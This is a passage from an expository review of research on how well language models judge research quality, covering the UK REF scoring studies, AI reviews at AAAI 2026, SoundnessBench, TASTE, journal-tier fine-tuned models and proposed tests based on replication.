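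Answer keys written by models can be worse. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. When they deliberately gave graders wrong references, the graders occasionally noticed the error and still graded the answer correctly. A researcher who measured only agreement with the key would have counted those grades as failures.

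One remedy is to re-examine every disagreement between the model and the answer key, as the physicists did, before deciding which is wrong. Rechecking a sample of the matching answers would also help, because the model and the key can share errors that a review of disagreements would miss. Shared errors are possible even in the physics test, since some of the specialists had used AI.

Specialists in medicine often can't settle a disagreement by redoing a calculation, as they can in physics. Afrasyab suggests that the two clinicians may have disagreed because they had different but defensible policies, with one wanting a model to ask for the missing facts before advising and the other accepting conditional advice with a suitable warning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also cautions that human annotations may not always be a reliable ground truth. For questions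 like these, researchers should choose a policy and write it into the rubric before they measure agreement. Otherwise, they won't know whether low agreement reflects a bad grader or a different policy.

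## Judging the quality of research across disciplines

In the physics test, specialists could settle a disagreement with GPT-6 Astra by redoing the calculation. No calculation can show whether a history article is original or whether a proposed experiment deserves money. Researchers who test models on such questions mostly compare the models' answers with human opinion, and people disagree a lot. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies in which peer reviewers' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.17.

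Reviewers agree with each other so little that a model can disagree with most of a paper's reviewers and still be as good a judge as they are. The largest studies avoid this problem by averaging opinions over many papers.

### Britain's national assessment

The UK periodically grades its universities' research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). In the 2021 round, about 1,100 assessors spent a year scoring 185,594 pieces of work, mostly journal articles, from one star ("recognised nationally") to four ("world-leading"). The scores reflect originality, significance and rigour, and help decide how universities share about £2 billion a year.

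Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, tested whether GPT-4o mini could reproduce these judgements:

1. In each of the REF's 34 fields, they took up to 200 articles, half from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest-scoring.
2. They gave the model each article's title and abstract, along with instructions based on the assessors' own guidelines, and asked for a score.
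3. They repeated this 30 times per article and averaged the scores. The model may give the same article three stars on one run and four on the next, so the average separates a borderline four from a solid three.
4. They correlated these averages with the average REF score of the department that had submitted the article.

The study used departmental averages because the REF's organisers had destroyed the scores of individual articles. The correlation was positive in 33 of the 34 fields. It was generally highest in the health and life sciences and lowest in the arts and humanities. For example, it was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, but 0.08 in philosophy.

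A department's average score is a poor substitute for an article's own score. An excellent article from a weak department counts as weak, which lowers the correlation even for an accurate grader. But the substitute can also raise the correlation if strong and weak departments work on different subjects. In the psychology sample, a grader that simply preferred laboratory science would have done very well. The top department, at Imperial College London, submitted mostly neuroscience, such as a study of nerve regeneration in rodents with spinal injuries. Lower-scoring departments submitted social science, such as a study of psychotherapists working remotely during the pandemic.

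There is some sign of such a preference. The model gave its lowest score among Imperial's articles to an international randomised trial of music therapy for autistic children, which found no benefit. Thelwall and Yaghi point out that the result is important because the therapy is widely used.

Another worry is that the model could have learned the departmental scores in training, since they are public. To use them, it would have to work out which department an article came from. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which ChatGPT could rarely identify an article's department, or even its journal, from the title and abstract. That makes simple recall unlikely, but it doesn't resolve the problem of subjects.

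### The anomaly in clinical medicine

In clinical medicine the correlation was −0.12, and a partly new sample gave almost the same result. Thelwall and Yaghi suspected that the way abstracts are written was the cause. Doctors may act on a clinical article, so its authors have reason to be careful, and a model that takes claims at face value would undervalue cautious articles. One trial's abstract concluded that a procedure for high blood pressure "might be a useful adjunctive therapy", while a more theoretical study of blood sugar claimed "significant insight". Peters and Chin-Yee's counts, described earlier, also show that abstracts in leading medical journals are more cautious than those in general science journals.

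*Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT* (Thelwall, Jiang and Bath, 2025) followed up with nearly all the clinical medicine articles, instead of those from the extreme departments. It scored 9,872 articles and found a weak but clearly positive correlation of 0.134. Thelwall later attributed the earlier negative result to the unusual specialties of the few departments in the first sample. The same flaw may have inflated the model's results in psychology.

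Even a perfect grader would have scored only 0.226 on this test, because that is the correlation between the articles' real scores and their departments' averages. If the model's errors have nothing to do with the department, then

r(model, department) = r(model, article) × r(article, department)

The model's correlation with the articles' real scores would then be 0.134 / 0.226, or about 0.59, which would be respectable given how little reviewers agree. But the assumption is doubtful, because when Thelwall did the same division for every field in a later study, one result was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

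In the follow-up, among the 100 journals with the most articles, a journal's average score from ChatGPT rose with its REF score but fell slightly as its citation rate rose. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT may be ineffective at judging work in prestigious medical journals, research that directly affects human health, or both. Misjudging these articles would arguably do the most harm.

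### A hundred thousand articles

*In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) extended the method to 107,212 articles in all 34 fields, with five scores per article. Across all the articles, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.420 with departmental averages, compared with 0.223 for early citation rates, the usual cheap measure of an article's importance. GPT-4o's scores had the stronger correlation in 26 fields when compared with early citations, and in 21 when compared with citations collected almost four years later. Citations had a clear advantage only in physics. The queries for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together cost about $3,000.

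The published version, *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026), adds GPT-5 mini, which did better still. When scores were averaged by department, it beat citations in 31 fields, with correlations as high as 0.905. Mistakes about single articles cancel out in these averages, as they did for the graders that ranked whole systems well. In clinical medicine, averaging GPT-4o mini's scores by department raised its correlation from 0.134 to 0.395. The 0.905 correlation is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the model scores any one article.

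It is also hard to call this an assessment of the research. Thelwall writes that the model is "only guessing" from the abstract, and reports that giving it the full text makes its scores worse. Thelwall and Yaghi warn that if universities used such scores, authors would have a strong incentive to exaggerate in their abstracts.

Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, avoid the problem of missing article scores by having GPT-4o mini score 1,872 statements about departments' research environments. Departments submit these long statements to the REF, covering strategy, staff, income and facilities, and the panels' scores for them are available for each department. The correlation with the experts' scores was above 0.6 in 27 of the 34 fields, but it was weak or absent in classics and in clinical medicine. An odd sample of departments is therefore probably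 not the whole reason for the poor results in medicine.

But the experts' own scores for these statements may not measure quality very well. After the previous REF, panels complained of difficulty in "separating quality in research environment from quality in writing about it". A language model's scores could therefore match the experts' scores because both favour good writing.

### AI reviews at a large conference

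Conference reviewers need to find what is wrong with a paper as well as score it. AAAI, a major conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human reviewer.

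The system ran on GPT-5. It first converted each paper into text that preserved equations and tables, since early tests had shown that the model misread these in the original file. It then examined the paper in five separate passes:

- whether the evidence supports the paper's main argument;
- whether the paper is clear;
- whether the experiments and comparisons are adequate;
- whether the equations, proofs and algorithms are correct;
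- how much the paper adds to published work.

The model could run code during the passes on experiments and correctness, and search the web during the last pass. It then wrote a draft, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost.

Authors and members of the programme committee rated both kinds of review in a survey that drew 5,834 responses. They marked their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2. The table shows the gap between the average ratings for eight of the nine qualities compared, with positive numbers where AI reviews did better:

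| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
| --- | --- |
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

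Respondents thought the AI reviewer both caught more technical errors and made more. Among committee members, 47% agreed that it had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

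The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which review came from the AI. The AI reviews' lack of scores may also have helped them, because authors can more easily forgive criticism that doesn't come with a recommendation to reject. Authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But authors found them more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, so resentment over rejection can't fully explain the preference.

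Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on opinions of the reviews. They had GPT-5.4 plant flaws in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered versions with one flaw each. GPT-5 with a single prompt found 43% of the flaws, and the full system found 64%. The full system found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance, which fits the complaints in the survey. In some cases, the system spotted the flaw during its pass on significance but left it out of the final review. The test didn't measure how many false alarms the system raised.

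The organisers checked 1,356 citations in 100 reviews written by the system and found one mistake, a real paper that the review had assigned to the wrong conference.

### Spotting an unsound plan

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise an unsound research plan before anyone carries it out. Unlike a journal referee, a funder has to judge a study without knowing how it turned out, and so does an AI agent choosing which of its own ideas to pursue.

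They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, whose reviewers give a separate score for soundness. They kept 1,099 papers on which the reviewers had largely agreed, 641 of them sound and 458 unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments and left out the results. Twelve models had to say whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis, first with a neutral prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong. These are some of the results:

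| Model | Neutral: unsound plans rejected | Neutral: sound plans accepted | Strict: unsound plans rejected | Strict: sound plans accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 98.9% | 87.1% | 25.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |

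With the neutral prompt, the average model approved 74% of the unsound plans. The strict prompt mostly made models reject more plans, sound and unsound alike, and GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. The average model got no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. One measure of this ability is the percentage of unsound plans rejected plus the percentage of sound plans accepted, minus 100. Guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100. The average model scored 18 with the neutral prompt and 16 with the strict one, although Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 25 to 39.

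ICLR's reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their view of the method, so Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models saw. On average, the models still approved 65% of the plans these experts considered unsound.

The experts' verdicts also suggest how much a person can tell from the plan alone. The published percentages imply that the experts rejected about 92% of the plans that ICLR's reviewers had found unsound and accepted 58% of the sound ones, which gives a score of 50 on the measure above. On the same 327 plans and ICLR labels, the average model scored 18 with the neutral prompt and the best scored 38. The size of the gap is uncertain because only one expert judged each plan, and Ho and colleagues don't treat the experts as a benchmark for human performance.

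The models can detect serious flaws in method. When researchers altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was much less sensitive to subtler flaws, which funders most need help finding.

### Choosing the better proposal

A research proposal can be sound without being worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the ability to judge which proposals are worth doing in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

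Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, when a researcher reported strong confidence in a preference, the two researchers from the other pair agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations to learn why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. More often, they had different expectations of whether a technique would work (23%) or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%).

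The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers would agree with an estimated 77% of these choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the others ranged down to about 41%. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so there is little evidence that any of these models could do the task at all.

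Some of the failures look like biases rather than a lack of knowledge. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave a proposal too much credit for answering the question that prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but did worse than guessing on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt improved models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

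Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, but general ability doesn't seem to be enough. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but they scored near chance at matching the researchers' preferences in TASTE.

### Training a model on what journals published

All the models discussed so far were general-purpose and had to apply written criteria. Gong, Li and Zhou think this is the wrong approach because editors and reviewers can't fully put their standards into words. The researchers instead fine-tuned small models on thousands of decisions by a field's journals about what to publish.

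The study covered eight social sciences, from psychology to public administration. In each, experts sorted journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". Software reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The models trained on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches per field, each labelled with its journal's tier. The test used other articles, all published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

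In management, the test had 120 pitches, and the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge them. The last column of the table corrects for guessing, as in the test of GPT-5 without images:

| Judge | Right tier | Corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% | 46% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6% | 22% |
| Average of 11 leading general-purpose models | 31.1% | 8% |

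Qwen3-4B has only 4 billion parameters. In the other fields, the best fine-tuned model scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, while leading general-purpose models averaged about 32%. GPT-5.5 was no more accurate when it reasoned at length than when it answered at once. The fine-tuned models also had higher confidence when they were right, so an editor could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to people. Training all 24 models in the main comparison required about $80 in fees plus about 72 hours on a single data-centre chip.

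This is the best result for specialised graders in any field covered here. The gap is far larger than the one between the medical models and their general-purpose counterparts, and a single university department could afford the training.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts. Each expert judged eight pitches, so the majority vote for a pitch rested on about three opinions, and Gong and colleagues left out the ties. The model was given 4,479 labelled examples, while the experts relied on experience. The test also counts experts as wrong if they rated an idea as excellent and the article appeared in a lesser journal, although they may have been right about the idea.

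### Prestige or quality?

One objection is that these models may only have learned which kinds of work prestigious journals tend to publish. The models were never given a journal's name, but a research question can reveal a good deal about where an article appeared. If the top journals in a field favour certain theories or topics, a model can learn to recognise those without assessing whether an idea is good.

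The score in psychology makes this more plausible. A pitch omits the sample, the statistics and the findings, all of which matter to a journal's decision. The best model still identifies the right tier 85.5% of the time, so the tiers probably differ a lot in subject or style, much as the REF's strong and weak psychology departments did.

Gong and colleagues argue that the models learned something real about each field. Three quite different models all improved in every field, and roughly the same fields were easy or hard for all of them. In management, the fine-tuned models agreed with one another far more (a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60) than the human judges did (0.03 to 0.05). These results show that the pitches contain a consistent pattern, but models trained on the same labels would agree just as well if that pattern reflected fashion rather than quality.

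A better defence is that prestige and quality overlap. Editors of top journals reject most of what they receive, and the importance of the question is surely one of their reasons. A model that predicts their choices would pick up some of what makes a question important. The paper rightly treats a journal's tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not as a measure of the work's true quality. The results show that a small model can learn where a kind of idea tends to appear, but not how much of that reflects quality, because the labels mix quality with prestige.

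A model that has learned to recognise prestige rather than quality could still help an author choose a journal. But if a funder used it to choose projects, it would favour ideas similar to those the field already rewards, and the resulting publications would become training data for the next model.

### Tests that don't rely on opinion

The studies above measure models' agreement with assessors, reviewers, researchers or editors. Testing whether a model recognises good research requires comparing its judgements with how the research later turned out.

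Replication is probably the best test where it is possible. Researchers could record a model's scores for a set of new studies, repeat a random sample of them, and check whether those with high scores held up more often. Comparing only articles from the same tier of journal would address the objection about prestige, since a model that relied only on prestige would do no better than chance. The test would be expensive. If 60% of the highly rated studies replicated and 40% of the others did, researchers would need about 100 replications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

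Later use of research is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Gong and colleagues object to citations because they build up over years and depend on an author's connections and the journal's prestige. Counting how often other groups adopt a method or dataset would be better. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from the literature available in 2025, with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched people's broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This is a fair test of whether models can anticipate a field, but a proposal that nobody else pursued could be a bad idea or an unusually good one.

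Proposals raise a further difficulty, because nobody learns what the rejected ones would have achieved. A funder could solve this by funding a random selection of the proposals a model ranks low as well as those it ranks high, then having people who don't know the rankings assess the results.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the closest existing test of this kind, produced very different results from TASTE. It gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. The model's score depends on how well the research turns out and how much computing it needs. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, though the error range is 1.15 to 4.37.

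Both results could be right, because TasteVal supplies the problem and lets the model learn from each experiment, while TASTE tests the choice of problem and approach before there are any results. The models' preferences in TASTE may also be better than they look, and the ten researchers often wrong. Carrying out both proposals in each of the 92 pairs would show whether the models or the researchers chose better. The proposals follow the format of projects that last about four months, so a large laboratory could try at least some of them.

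This approach works best in fields where experiments are quick. A clinical trial may take years, and an interpretation of a Greek text may never be tested. It would be hardest to prove the experts right in philosophy and classics, where the link between the models' scores and the experts' was also among the weakest.
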